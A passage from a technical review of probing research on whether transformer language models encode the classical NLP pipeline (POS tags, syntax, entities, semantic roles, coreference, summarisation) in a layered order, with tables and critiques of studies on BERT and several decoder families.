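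Scores peaked later and varied more between layers when words had no context. With context, scores stayed at 80–90% of their peak through large parts of each model. Changing the extraction method affected the results about as much as changing the model or architecture. But with the averaged vectors, scores for properties such as frequency tended to peak earlier across the ten models than scores for concreteness or emotional tone.

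For every pair of models, the researchers calculated the rank correlation between the depths of the 58 properties, which would be 1 for identical orders. It was above 0.30 for all pairs and above 0.70 for some pairs with the same architecture. Most of these properties have no counterpart in the classical pipeline, so the study supports a general trend from properties of word use to properties of meaning but doesn't test the order of parsing, entities and roles.

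### Structural probes and long links

Structural probes, which must find the links in a parse, can have their own bias. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) trained such probes on layer 16 of the 24-layer BERT and of two 32-layer decoders, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. They tested the probes on natural text and on 80,000 artificial sentences designed to separate distance from other factors.

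In sentences such as "The mouse quickly and silently moves", the adverbs separate the subject from its verb without adding another noun. A distance of three words lowered accuracy on the subject–verb link by about 40 percentage points. Links deep in the parse tree were also harder to find. At a depth of ten in natural text, the trained probe did about as well as measuring distances between the model's original vectors.

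In sentences with nested clauses, the distance between a subject and its verb mattered more to probe performance than how deeply they were nested. In "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves", "fox" and "protects" are the most deeply nested subject and verb, but they are next to each other. Probes found these inner links more easily than the outer ones, which are farther apart.

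Even one phrase between the subject and the verb could cause an error. In "The keys to the cabinet are big", the probe tended to link "are" to both "keys" and "cabinet". Errors were more common when the nearby noun had the same grammatical number as the subject, because the verb's form then matched both nouns. Errors depended little on how predictable a word was from its context.

Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest several possible causes. Most links in the training data join neighbouring words, so training may bias the probe toward short links. The model may also encode long links poorly, or in a non-linear form that this kind of probe cannot detect. Training the probe on sentences with more long links would help distinguish these explanations. The probe was still far more accurate overall than a baseline that used only the distance between words.

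The study tested only one layer of each model, so it cannot show whether the bias changes with depth. But the bias could partly explain why *Derivational Probing* found that BERT connects phrases to the verb in later layers, since those links are often long.

### Agreement across the literature

*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 articles on syntax in transformer language models, published up to July 2025. Of these, 56 used probes and reported where syntactic information was strongest, most often in the middle layers. The reviewers note that these studies usually describe syntax as stronger there, without claiming that it is absent elsewhere. They also found the boundary between "middle" and "upper" layers somewhat subjective.

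Success in decoding syntax is also common, reported by 85% of 147 studies with probes. Graichen and colleagues warn that publication bias may have raised this figure. The studies also overlap heavily in what they tested. BERT accounts for 30% of all the results in the review, or 58% with its variants, and 69% of the articles cover only English. Dozens of studies that agree about BERT in English provide less independent support than the same number of studies across different models and languages would.

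In behavioural tests, models generally did better on formal syntax, such as agreement, than on phenomena that also involve meaning. Success rates in probing studies showed no clear difference of this kind. A probe may therefore recover a property that the model handles poorly in practice.

The reviewers distinguish a strict pipeline, with a separate module for each step, from a gradual change in which the stages overlap, and they think the gradual view fits the literature better. However, their conclusion about the middle layers concerns only syntax. Finding that syntax is strongest at layer 7 does not show whether entities or semantic roles come before it.

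### What remains of the order

The early position of POS tagging has the broadest support. It appears in the expected layers reported by Tenney, Das and Pavlick, in BERT's own word predictions and, on average, in the gains from one layer to the next. With conditional probing, POS neared its peak one layer before dependencies and entities. POS tagging comes early only on average, since names and unusual tags can need much more context than determiners.

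Coreference tends to come late, but distance may explain much of this. Slobodkin and colleagues found that the gap between semantic roles and coreference ranged from negligible to large, depending on the mix of context lengths. The evidence is weakest for the order of the steps in between. Constituents come before semantic roles when distance is controlled for, but when Fayyaz and colleagues used description length, semantic roles peaked before dependencies. Entities can come before or after dependencies, depending on the data and the measure.

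A study that claims an order now needs to address several alternative explanations:

| Alternative explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| One task has longer spans or links | Compare tasks at the same context lengths, or give them the same mix |
| Mixing neighbouring words helps even without training | Run the same probes on an untrained copy of the model |
| The probe memorises words or exploits label frequencies | Use a control task suited to the shortcut |
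| The result depends on the summary statistic | Report the full curve, the best layer and the gains |
| The information is present but at another token | Probe several positions and ways of extracting vectors |
| A structural probe prefers short links | Train and test it on sentences with varied distances |
| The order is specific to one model | Repeat the study on separately trained models |

Slobodkin and colleagues recommend comparing several tasks on a single factor, such as distance, by plotting the expected layer for each range of that factor. They recommend the natural direct effect when a study examines several factors at once or has a realistic mix of examples to use. Retraining only the probe with new random seeds does not replace the last control in the table, because Kunz and Kuhlmann averaged every result over ten such seeds and their seven BERT models still disagreed.

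## Do decoder models of different families and sizes show the same order?

The evidence for the textbook order is weaker in decoders than in BERT. A 2025 preprint reported that the order persists in recent models, but studies of a single task or boundary have found it at very different depths in different model families. The order is also harder to measure in decoders, because a token's vector contains no information from later words.

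### What a decoder's vectors can contain

"Close" is an adjective in "They watched the close race" and a noun in "They watched the close of trading". The words before it are the same, so a decoder computes the same vector for "close" in both sentences, at every layer. A probe on that vector therefore predicts the same part of speech for both and gets one of them wrong.

Names have the same problem. In the BERT study's example "china today blacked out a cnn interview", the evidence that "china today" is a broadcaster comes after the name.

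Tasks with two spans are less affected, since the model can use the earlier span when it processes the later one. To decide whether "it" refers to Meridian Bank, a probe can use the vector for "it", which can contain information about the bank's name and everything in between.

This difference could affect the order of the tasks. The expected layer excludes examples that a probe never gets right. In a decoder, these include POS tags and entity types that depend on later words, some of which BERT resolves only in its higher layers. POS tagging and NER could therefore seem to come earlier in a decoder because some of their hardest examples are excluded. Fewer of the hard coreference examples would be excluded, so coreference would seem to come later by comparison.

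A researcher can avoid this by probing a later token. In "They watched the close race", the vector for "race" can encode that "close" is an adjective. But attention first has to move information about "close" to the position of "race", so the measured depth also depends on the layer where this happens.

### Eight pipeline tasks, then two properties of words

The broadest claim about decoders comes from *Echoes of BERT*, an October 2025 version of the study later published as *Model Internal Sleuthing*. It covered eight pipeline tasks in models from BERT to Llama 3.1. It reported that modern models still follow the classical order, with POS tags and dependencies in the early layers, entities and semantic roles in the middle layers, and coreference and relations in the later ones.

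This order matches BERT's only roughly, since Tenney and colleagues found a lower expected layer for entities than for dependencies. The division into three broad groups also doesn't show whether entities come before semantic roles.

The version that Li and Subramani published in July 2026 at ACL, a major language-processing conference, focuses on the identity (base form) and inflection of single words. The paper credits earlier research on models such as BERT and GPT-2 with finding the layered order, and cites Niu, Lu and Penn's argument that depth alone does not explain it. Its own results cover only the early stages of the pipeline, because CoreNLP finds base forms right after POS tags and inflection is closely related to POS.

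Li and Subramani report accuracy at five relative depths. The table gives percentages for linear probes on English text. The last column shows the lowest and highest inflection scores across the five depths.

| Model | Word identity, 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Inflection, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 12 layers | 85.8 | 77.3 | 66.5 | 56.4 | 50.7 | 93.4–97.7 |
| GPT-2 Small | 84.0 | 73.7 | 67.1 | 61.8 | 53.0 | 90.9–97.1 |
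| GPT-2 XL | 90.6 | 82.7 | 73.7 | 69.0 | 60.9 | 91.5–97.4 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 98.0 | 92.8 | 86.5 | 82.9 | 77.2 | 94.2–98.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 94.4 | 81.7 | 69.4 | 79.2 | 72.8 | 93.6–97.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 83.2 | 88.3 | 75.5 | 80.8 | 76.3 | 89.7–97.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 84.5 | 79.9 | 61.0 | 65.4 | 59.9 | 91.3–96.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.6 | 95.2 | 76.9 | 80.8 | 78.1 | 91.5–97.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.4 | 79.4 | 79.6 | 81.6 | 74.9 | 91.2–97.6 |

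Li and Subramani conclude that word identity becomes harder to read with depth while inflection stays readable throughout. Their conclusion about word identity best fits the older models, BERT, GPT-2 and Pythia, where probe scores for it fall at every step. In Gemma 2, OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, these scores rise again between 50% and 75% depth, by almost ten points in Gemma 2.

The best layer can mean little, as the results for inflection show. Among the five depths, inflection is most decodable at 25% in Qwen2.5 7B, at 50% in BERT and at 75% in Llama 3.1, but within each model the scores at those three depths differ by at most 1.1 points. The probe already does well at layer 0, because an ending such as "-ed" is usually enough to identify the inflection.

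Results from five other languages broadly agree. Inflection accuracy exceeded 90% at most depths in Chinese, French, German and Russian, and was slightly lower in Turkish. Accuracy on word identity fell furthest in Turkish, from about 95% to 25%. Turkish words take many endings, so there are many rare forms for a probe to learn.

Li and Subramani also probed the output of attention separately from the full vectors. In the middle layers, word-identity accuracy was roughly 20–40% on attention outputs and 60–90% on full vectors. Attention in those layers therefore seems to add little information about a word's identity, and much of what a probe finds there may have come from lower layers.

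Li and Subramani cite two studies that provide more evidence about syntax. One found that GPT-2 captures syntactic structure in the first third of its layers. The other found a shift towards abstract features in the early-to-middle layers of models such as Llama and OLMo. Both findings are compatible with syntax emerging early, but neither study compares syntax with entities, semantic roles and coreference.

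### Semantic roles in GPT-2 and Pythia

*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (Griffiths and Musolesi, 2026) gives depths for semantic roles in two decoder families. It treats semantic role labeling as question answering. For the sentence "The dog took a long walk in the park", one question is "Who took a walk?", with the answer "the dog". The model reads the question first, so its vectors for the sentence can depend on the question. A linear probe then scores each token as a possible start or end of the answer.

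The probe's task is harder than in edge probing because it has to find the participant as well as recognise its role. It is also limited by the decoder, where a word's vector can't reflect the words that come after it. For the question "Who bit someone?", the vectors for "The dog" are identical in "The dog bit the child" and "The dog was bitten by the child", so the probe gives these words the same scores in both sentences. It can choose the right answer in the second sentence only by scoring "the child", which comes after "was bitten by", higher than "The dog".

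Here are the best layers and the results of an experiment on individual neurons. The Pythia layer numbers are calculated from the reported relative depths.

| Model | Parameters | Layers | Best layer for roles | Relative depth | Change in agent F1 without "agent neurons" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 124M | 12 | 11 | 92% | −9.4 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 355M | 24 | 17 | 71% | −0.8 |
| Pythia 70M | 70M | 6 | 1 | 17% | −8.3 |
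| Pythia 160M | 160M | 12 | 4 | 33% | −1.5 |
| Pythia 410M | 410M | 24 | 10 | 42% | +0.5 |

GPT-2 Small and Pythia 160M both have 12 layers, but their best layers are seven apart. The best layers of GPT-2 Medium and Pythia 410M, which both have 24 layers, are also seven apart. The best layer therefore depends heavily on model family, even among models of similar size. The study can't identify the cause, because the two families were trained on different texts and also differ in architecture. Pythia runs attention and the feed-forward network in parallel within a layer, while GPT-2 runs them one after the other.

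The effect of size is inconsistent across families. The best relative depth is lower in the larger GPT-2 than in the smaller one, but it rises with each larger Pythia. Griffiths and Musolesi describe both families as showing a "depth gradient", although the trends are opposite.

They also trained four small decoders, with 2, 4, 6 and 8 layers. In each, the best result came from the last layer or from the rescaling step just after it. They report that the best layer gets deeper as models grow, but the layer number rose only because the larger models had more layers. The best layer's relative depth did not change.

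The scores were low, so it is less certain which layer is best. The best F1 was 31.2 in GPT-2 Small and 35.1 in GPT-2 Medium. The researchers trained the layer-by-layer probes for their own models on only 500 examples, and the best scores ranged from 17.2 to 30.8.

In a related experiment, much of the apparent benefit of pretrained layers depended on adapting the input to them. Griffiths and Musolesi first froze the transformer layers but trained the look-up vectors for each token. Their largest model then scored 44.7, compared with 26.1 for a copy with random layers and 65.8 when they trained the whole model on the task. When they also froze the look-up vectors, except the one for the token that separates the question from the sentence, the gap between the pretrained and random layers shrank from 18.6 points to 3.6. In the two smallest models, the gap was no longer statistically significant.

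### Neurons linked to semantic roles

The last column of the table comes from an ablation, an experiment that disables part of a model to see what changes. In each layer's feed-forward network, Griffiths and Musolesi selected up to 20 neurons whose activity helped to separate agents, the participants who do something, from other roles. In GPT-2 and Pythia, they trained a probe, set the selected neurons to zero and tested the probe again. When they disabled random neurons instead, the agent score changed by no more than 0.4 points.

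The agent neurons mattered in the smallest model of each family but hardly at all in the largest. Griffiths and Musolesi infer that larger models spread role information over more of the network. The limit of 20 neurons per layer could contribute to this pattern, because 20 is a smaller share of a wider layer. The limit probably explains little of the difference between GPT-2 Small and Medium, because Medium has only a third more neurons per layer.

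Disabling whole attention and feed-forward blocks gave a less clear answer. To account for 80% of the effect on agents, the researchers needed an average of 11.3 of the 24 blocks in GPT-2 Small (47%) and 21.3 of the 48 in GPT-2 Medium (44%). The effect was therefore spread over more blocks in the larger model, but over a slightly smaller share of them.

In their own models, the researchers disabled the neurons before training the whole model on the task. The agent score fell by 2.9 and 1.9 points in the two smallest models but rose by 1.9 and 14.4 points in the two largest. They interpret the rise as a sign that the neurons had become unhelpful and were interfering. However, each figure comes from a single training run, and the 14.4-point rise was from a score of only 9.6.

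In the four-layer model, neurons linked to agents, locations and manner were concentrated in the first two layers, although the probe did best on the last layer. The model may start to separate these roles early and make them easier to read later, in which case "the layer for semantic roles" could mean either an early layer or the last one.

### Two boundaries in Llama and Qwen

In *Emergent Hierarchical Structure in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Dong and Xu (2025) looked for sharp transitions between groups of layers instead of estimating a depth for each task. They studied eight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, four from Meta's Llama family and four from Alibaba's Qwen family. They report that two boundaries divide every model's layers into a local segment for words and simple syntax, an intermediate one for syntax and meaning, and a global one for discourse.

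To find the boundaries, they combined three signals that compare each layer with the next:

- **Vector similarity.** This measures how much the arrangement of the texts' vectors changes, using a statistic called centred kernel alignment.
- **Probe scores.** This is the relative change in the average F1 of seven probes, $|\bar{F}_1(\ell+1) - \bar{F}_1(\ell)| \,/\, \bar{F}_1(\ell)$.
- **Attention patterns.** This measures how much the distribution of attention over the text changes.

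The signals had weights of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, and the boundaries were peaks in the combined curve. To estimate the uncertainty, Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis on 1,000 random resamples of the data:

| Model | Layers | First boundary | 95% interval | Second boundary | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 10 | 2–24 | 23 | 8–30 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 15 | 3–29 | 28 | 11–37 |
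| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 13 | 2–24 | 26 | 9–30 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 28 | 3–62 | 55 | 16–76 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 32 | 2 | 3–23 | 12 | 9–30 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 40 | 2 | 2–2 | 9 | 6–8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 7 | 2–21 | 24 | 9–26 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | 4 | 3–36 | 28 | 12–45 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that model family determines where the boundaries fall. The first boundary is at 31–41% of the depth in the Llama models and at 5–25% in the Qwen models.

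The intervals are too wide to support this. For Llama 3 70B, the interval spans layers 3 to 62 for the first boundary and layers 16 to 76 for the second. In all four Llama models, the interval for the first boundary runs from below 10% of the depth to above 70%, so it includes most of the Qwen range. Two of the Qwen1.5 boundaries fall outside their own intervals. One of these is the second boundary of Qwen1.5 14B, the only model whose boundaries the researchers classify as stable.

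Zhang and colleagues attribute the wide intervals to gradual transitions in the models. That may be right, but an unreliable method would also produce wide intervals. If the transitions are gradual, they have no exact layer, and the closeness of four Llama estimates would mean little.

The separation between the families also disappears when each signal is considered alone. These are the positions of the first boundary as a percentage of depth, calculated from the reported layers:

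| Signal | Llama models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|
| Vector similarity | 4–19% | 5–11% |
| Probe scores | 4–38% | 17–38% |
| Attention patterns | 5–31% | 8–28% |
| All three combined | 31–41% | 5–25% |

In Llama 3 70B, each signal alone puts the first boundary at layer 3 or 4, but the combined curve puts it at layer 28. The earlier boundary would place this model at the bottom of the Qwen range, and the Llama models would no longer look consistent.

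Even a well-located boundary would not show the order of the pipeline. The probe signal averages over all seven tasks, so one task's improvement can cancel another's decline. It also ignores the direction of change, which means a boundary could mark a layer where linguistic information becomes harder to read. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they added the names of the three segments afterwards, as descriptions.

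The probes' labels are another problem. The tags for parts of speech, dependencies, entities and semantic roles came from the kinds of programs that made up the classical pipeline, so the probes also learned to reproduce those programs' mistakes. If the mistakes follow simple cues, such as capital letters, lower layers may score higher by predicting them. The other three tasks use rough substitutes for linguistic properties, such as a token's length in place of its frequency. The hidden states are averages over all the tokens in a paragraph, which blurs the differences between words that most pipeline tasks depend on.

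Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the segments behave differently by adding random noise to one segment at a time. In Llama 2 13B, noise in the first segment raised the number of grammar errors per generated text from 0.33 to 13.18, while noise in the middle segment raised it only to 0.35. The first segment's sensitivity varied by a factor of 493 across the eight models.

Some of that variation may come from differences in the size of the values inside each model. The researchers adjusted the noise for the number of layers in a segment but not for the size of the vectors, and the same noise disturbs small values more than large ones. Li and Subramani found values of about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5 1.5B, while those in the 8B Llama model reached only 30 to 40.

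A comparison with randomly placed boundaries did not support the detected ones ($p = 1.00$ for all eight models). Zhang and colleagues attribute this to running only 20 random trials per model and recommend at least 50. So far, the noise experiment shows that models are more sensitive in some layers than in others, but not that the detected boundaries separate those layers better than random ones would.

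### What is known about size

In BERT, each pipeline step stayed at roughly the same relative depth when the model doubled in size. In decoders, the best layer for semantic roles changes in both relative depth and layer number. The best layers are 1, 4 and 10 in the three Pythia models and 11 and 17 in the two GPT-2 models.

Zhang and colleagues found almost no correlation between a model's size and the relative position of its boundaries ($r = 0.17$ for the first and $-0.06$ for the second). They take this to rule out a steady effect of size. But with eight models, a correlation would have to reach about 0.71 to be significant at the 5% level. For the first boundary, a standard calculation gives a 95% interval from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the data are compatible with a strong correlation in either direction.

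Size is also hard to separate from other differences between models. Li and Subramani list about 8 billion training tokens for GPT-2, 300 billion for Pythia 6.9B, 15 trillion for Llama 3.1 and 18 trillion for Qwen2.5. They also probed OLMo 2 and Pythia at several points during training. Probes could decode inflection well from early on, but word identity became harder to decode as training continued, especially in higher layers. A difference between an older small model and a newer large one may therefore come from the amount of training. The Pythia models allow a better test of size because their developers trained them all on the same text.

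Larger models usually have longer vectors, which can change a probe's score at layer 0. In Li and Subramani's inflection experiment, the linear probes' layer 0 accuracy on random labels, calculated from the reported accuracy and selectivity, was 59% for the 12-layer BERT, 64% for GPT-2 XL, 81% for Gemma 2 2B and 87% for Llama 3.1 8B. The longer vectors probably made individual words easier to memorise. A quarter of the way through the layers, BERT and Llama had similar accuracies of 49% and 46%. A measure that subtracts the layer 0 score could therefore differ between small and large models even if their higher layers worked in the same way.

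Model size may affect how well a task can be decoded more than it affects the layer where this happens. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) used probes in a study of how well language models predict brain activity. In Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, scores on discourse tasks such as coreference rose substantially with size, while the effects on syntax and semantics were moderate. The Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters showed the largest drops on discourse and reasoning, and the one with 7 billion had the best scores overall. These scores don't show whether the expected layer for coreference changes with size. It would rise if the improvement came mostly from higher layers, and stay the same if the improvement were equal at every layer, including layer 0.

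Tikhomirova and Wulff tested larger decoders, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, including Phi-4, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B. The partly shared order of word properties across these models is the best evidence that some ordering carries over to larger decoders from different families, though it provides little evidence about pipeline tasks. Parameter count is a poor guide to depth in these models. GPT-OSS-20B has only 24 layers, as many as the larger BERT, while the smaller Phi-4 has 40.

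None of these studies reports a depth for an individual pipeline task in a decoder with more than about 8 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues included a 70-billion-parameter model but combined the tasks into one score. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni separated syntax from meaning in the much larger DeepSeek-V3 without dividing either into pipeline steps. Probing requires a model's internal vectors, so outside researchers cannot probe the leading commercial models, whose developers do not release the weights.

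## Where does summarisation stand relative to the other tasks?

In the classical pipeline, summarisation came last because it used the output of the other steps. An ordinary probe can't test whether it also comes last in a language model, because a probe predicts labels and a summary is text. "Leipzig" has one correct entity type in the Meridian Bank sentence, but "Meridian Bank to close Leipzig branch" and "Leipzig to lose its Meridian Bank branch" are both acceptable summaries. A probe that could write summaries would itself be a language model, and its score would depend heavily on its own training.

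Two papers offer indirect evidence. In *Statistical Deficiency for Task Inclusion Estimation*, Fosse, Béchet and colleagues (2025) trained models on different tasks and tested how well one model's vectors predict another's. Their ranking puts summarisation above every linguistic task, as in the pipeline, but the rule behind the ranking gave wrong answers in the one experiment where the right answers were known. In *What Matters to an LLM?*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) reduced summarisation to a number for each word of the source text and found that this number is easiest to predict from middle-to-late layers.

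### What it means for one task to include another

Fosse and colleagues define a task as a joint probability distribution $P_{XY}$ over input texts $X$ and responses $Y$. They give every task the same input texts, so tasks can differ only in $P_{Y|X}$, the probability of each response to a given text. The responses are summaries for summarisation and written lists of names for NER.

The researchers define task $U$ as including task $V$ if learning to do $U$ provides information about how to do $V$, even if that information isn't enough to perform $V$. A model trained to summarise might respond to every request with a summary, even if its vectors separate organisations from places. The researchers therefore compare vectors instead of outputs, writing $Z_U$ for the vectors of a model fine-tuned on $U$ and $Z_V$ for those of a model fine-tuned on $V$.

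The exact measure is statistical deficiency:

$$\delta(P_{Z_U|Y_V} \to P_{Z_V|Y_V}) = \inf_{M} \left\lVert M \circ P_{Z_U|Y_V} - P_{Z_V|Y_V} \right\rVert_{TV}$$

$P_{Z_U|Y_V}$ is the distribution of the $U$ model's vectors for each answer to task $V$. $M$ is a transformation, possibly random, that turns those vectors into imitations of the $V$ model's vectors. The double bars denote total variation distance, the largest difference between two distributions' probabilities for the same event. Deficiency is therefore the error remaining in the best possible imitation, and it ranges from 0, for a perfect imitation, to 1.

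By a theorem Le Cam published in 1964, a deficiency of 0.05 means that the best classifier for $V$ using the $U$ model's vectors makes at most about five more errors per 100 texts than the best one using the $V$ model's own vectors. Deficiency also depends on direction, since a summariser's vectors might be enough to imitate a name recogniser's perfectly, while the name recogniser's vectors lack most of what a summariser needs.

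Deficiency is too hard to compute for the vectors of a language model, so Fosse and colleagues use a substitute called information sufficiency:

$$I_S(U \to V) = \hat{h}(Z_V) - \hat{h}(Z_V \mid Z_U)$$

$\hat{h}$ is an estimate of entropy. The researchers compute $\hat{h}(Z_V)$ by fitting a mixture of eight bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions to the $V$ model's vectors. They compute $\hat{h}(Z_V \mid Z_U)$ by training a small network that takes the $U$ model's vector for a text and predicts a similar mixture for the $V$ model's vector for that text. The difference between the two estimates is the uncertainty about the $V$ model's vectors that the $U$ model's vectors remove. This resembles usable information, with another model's vector in place of a label.

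Darrin, Formont and colleagues (2024) developed information sufficiency in *When is an Embedder More Promising than Another?* to rank embedders without labelled data. Embedders are models that turn texts or molecules into vectors. They scored each embedder by how well its vectors predicted those of the others, taking the median. Across 56 language tasks, this ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with the embedders' actual performance.

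Fosse and colleagues use the measure differently, by comparing its two directions. If $I_S(U \to V)$ is at least as large as $I_S(V \to U)$, they conclude that $U$ includes $V$. To rank several tasks, they add up the differences:

$$PP(U) = \sum_{V} \left[ I_S(U \to V) - I_S(V \to U) \right]$$

A task ranks high in predictive power if its vectors predict those of the other tasks well and the other tasks' vectors predict its own badly.

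### A check on artificial sequences

The researchers first tried the method on tasks whose relationship they knew. They generated 11 data sets of sequences with up to 30 symbols, using a vocabulary of ten. For each data set, they trained a one-layer transformer to predict the next symbol and then fine-tuned it separately on three tasks, which gave 33 models. Every example has a sequence and two test symbols:

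- **First:** does the first test symbol match the start of the sequence?
- **Last:** does the second test symbol match the end?
- **Combined:** do both match, only the first, only the second, or neither?

If a sequence starts with "a" and ends with "d", and the test symbols are "a" and "c", the answers are "yes" for First, "no" for Last and "only the first" for Combined. The Combined answer always determines the other two, so Combined includes both First and Last, but neither includes Combined.

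These are the average values of $I_S$:

| Vectors used for prediction | First's vectors | Combined's vectors | Last's vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.736 | 0.236 | 0.130 |
| Combined | 0.188 | 0.842 | 0.175 |
| Last | 0.123 | 0.223 | 0.715 |

Some comparisons give the expected results. Combined predicts Last's vectors better than First does (0.175 against 0.130), and First's vectors better than Last does (0.188 against 0.123).

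However, the inclusion rule fails here. First predicts Combined with a score of 0.236, while Combined predicts First with a score of only 0.188, so the rule implies that First includes Combined, although Combined is the most inclusive task. The rule also fails in this way for Last and Combined. Predictive power, calculated from the table, is 0.055 for First, 0.041 for Last and −0.096 for Combined, so Combined ranks lowest of the three.

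Fosse and colleagues acknowledge the problem and attribute it to entropy. Combined has four possible answers instead of two, and its vectors have an estimated entropy of 0.761, compared with 0.656 for First and 0.634 for Last. When a target has more entropy, there is more uncertainty to remove, so all the scores for predicting it are higher.

Entropy may not be the whole explanation. Dividing each score by the entropy of its target, as a rough correction, gives 0.31 for predicting Combined from First and 0.29 for predicting First from Combined, so the order is still wrong. The models' accuracy may also contribute. They averaged 81% on First and 85% on Last but only 61% on Combined, so the Combined models may not have learned everything their task includes.

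### Five tasks on the same news texts

For the main experiment, Fosse and colleagues used English news documents from OntoNotes, a collection with several layers of linguistic labels. They turned each task into text generation:

| Task | What the model writes |
|---|---|
| Syntax | subjects and objects of verbs |
| Semantic roles | each verb with who acts and who or what is affected |
| Entities | names, grouped by type |
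| Coreference | expressions that refer to the same thing |
| Summarisation | a short summary |

They fine-tuned the base and instruct versions of Llama 3 and Mistral 7B separately on each task, producing 20 fine-tuned models. Because they had only about 1,300 training examples, they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them.

The ranking uses layers 10 to 15 of Mistral 7B, or 31–47% of its depth. The researchers chose these layers by comparing each fine-tuned model with its original. There, the original's vectors predicted the fine-tuned model's much better than the reverse, which the researchers took as a sign that these layers encode most of what is specific to the task.

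The table gives $I_S$ averaged over the two Llama and two Mistral models. Each row is the task whose vectors make the prediction, and the last column is the predictive power calculated from these averages.

| | Summarisation | Coreference | Entities | Semantic roles | Syntax | Predictive power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | 1.197 | 0.959 | 1.041 | 1.038 | 1.092 | 0.84 |
| Coreference | 0.837 | 1.181 | 1.071 | 1.070 | 1.111 | 0.34 |
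| Entities | 0.815 | 0.936 | 1.198 | 1.117 | 1.136 | −0.28 |
| Semantic roles | 0.796 | 0.921 | 1.080 | 1.231 | 1.108 | −0.39 |
| Syntax | 0.843 | 0.938 | 1.095 | 1.071 | 1.215 | −0.50 |

The order from least to most inclusive is syntax, semantic roles, entities, coreference and summarisation, and it holds for all ten pairs of tasks. The differences between the two directions range from 0.12 to 0.25 for pairs that include summarisation, and from 0.13 to 0.17 for pairs of coreference with the three tasks below it. The differences among syntax, semantic roles and entities are only about 0.04. The researchers give no confidence intervals, which they considered hard to calculate after so much averaging.

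Fosse and colleagues describe this order as fully in line with the pipeline. It puts syntax before semantic roles, and it puts coreference after syntax and entities. But it also implies that recognising names includes labelling semantic roles, which the classical programs give no reason to expect, since a list of the people and companies in a text doesn't show who did what to whom.

The gap between syntax and semantic roles is small for a simpler reason. The researchers had cut both tasks down to save space, and the subject of a verb is often also the one who acts, so they expected the two tasks to look similar.

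### Other layers, and base against instruct models

Summarisation ranks first and coreference second in all four models, whichever layers the researchers use. The order of the other three tasks changes. They appear here from least to most inclusive:

| Layers | Both base models | Llama 3 instruct | Mistral instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | syntax, roles, entities | roles, syntax, entities | entities, roles, syntax |
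| All | syntax, entities, roles | roles, syntax, entities | entities, roles, syntax |
| 10 and above | syntax, entities, roles | roles, syntax, entities | entities, roles, syntax |
| 1–20 | syntax, roles, entities | syntax, roles, entities | roles, entities, syntax |

In the base models, including the deepest layers in the ranking puts entities before semantic roles instead of after them. Fosse and colleagues regard this change as noise, because the deepest layers deal more with output format. Yet "BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline" gives the same order, entities before roles, in its abstract. Both orders meet the requirements of the classical programs, so either could have counted as a rediscovery of the pipeline.

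The base models meet those requirements with every selection of layers. The instruct version of Llama 3 meets them only with layers 1 to 20. The instruct version of Mistral never does, because syntax always ranks above semantic roles. In layers 10 to 15, the predictive power of syntax is −0.7 in Mistral's base version and −0.2 in its instruct version, the largest difference between a base model and its instruct version.

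Fosse and colleagues suggest that instruct models' earlier training on many tasks could disturb how they represent a new one. Two models of each kind are too few to test this. In layers 1 to 20, the average base model and the average instruct model also never differ by more than 0.013 in $I_S$, and both averages give the order syntax, roles, entities, coreference, summarisation. The different rankings of individual models therefore come from small differences in score.

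### Why the scores differ by direction

Mutual information is symmetric, so the $U$ model's vectors carry exactly as much information about the $V$ model's vectors as the $V$ model's carry about the $U$ model's. A perfect estimate would therefore have the same value in both directions, and every pair of tasks would tie under the inclusion rule.

Suppose, for example, that the vectors for $V$ contain one fact about a text, whether it mentions a bank. The vectors for $U$ contain that fact and an unrelated one, whether a branch is closing, so $U$ includes $V$. Each fact is true of half the texts.

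| Prediction | Target's entropy | Uncertainty left | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| $V$ from $U$ | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| $U$ from $V$ | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The remaining uncertainty shows that one task includes the other, since $U$ determines $V$ but not vice versa. This is harder to see from mutual information because the larger task also starts with more uncertainty.

The values of $I_S$ differ by direction because they are estimates. Let $e_V$ be the error, in the same units, from describing the $V$ model's vectors with a Gaussian mixture, and $e_{V|U}$ the error from predicting them with the trained network. Then

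$$I_S(U \to V) = I(Z_U; Z_V) + e_V - e_{V|U}$$

and the difference between the two directions is

$$I_S(U \to V) - I_S(V \to U) = (e_V - e_{V|U}) - (e_U - e_{U|V})$$

The mutual information cancels out, leaving only the estimator's errors, and predictive power is a sum of these differences. The formula also shows that $I_S$, which Fosse and colleagues describe as a lower bound on mutual information, is one only if $e_V$ is no larger than $e_{V|U}$.

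The ranking still has some meaning, because the errors depend on how easily a network of this kind can turn one set of vectors into the other. It may be easy to discard details from a summariser's vectors and hard to reconstruct them from a parser's, and a difference in $I_S$ could reflect that. But it could equally reflect the shape of the vectors' distribution. If one task's vectors fall into irregular clusters that eight Gaussians describe badly, all the comparisons with that task will change, whether or not it includes the others.

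### Is summarisation inclusive, or only different?

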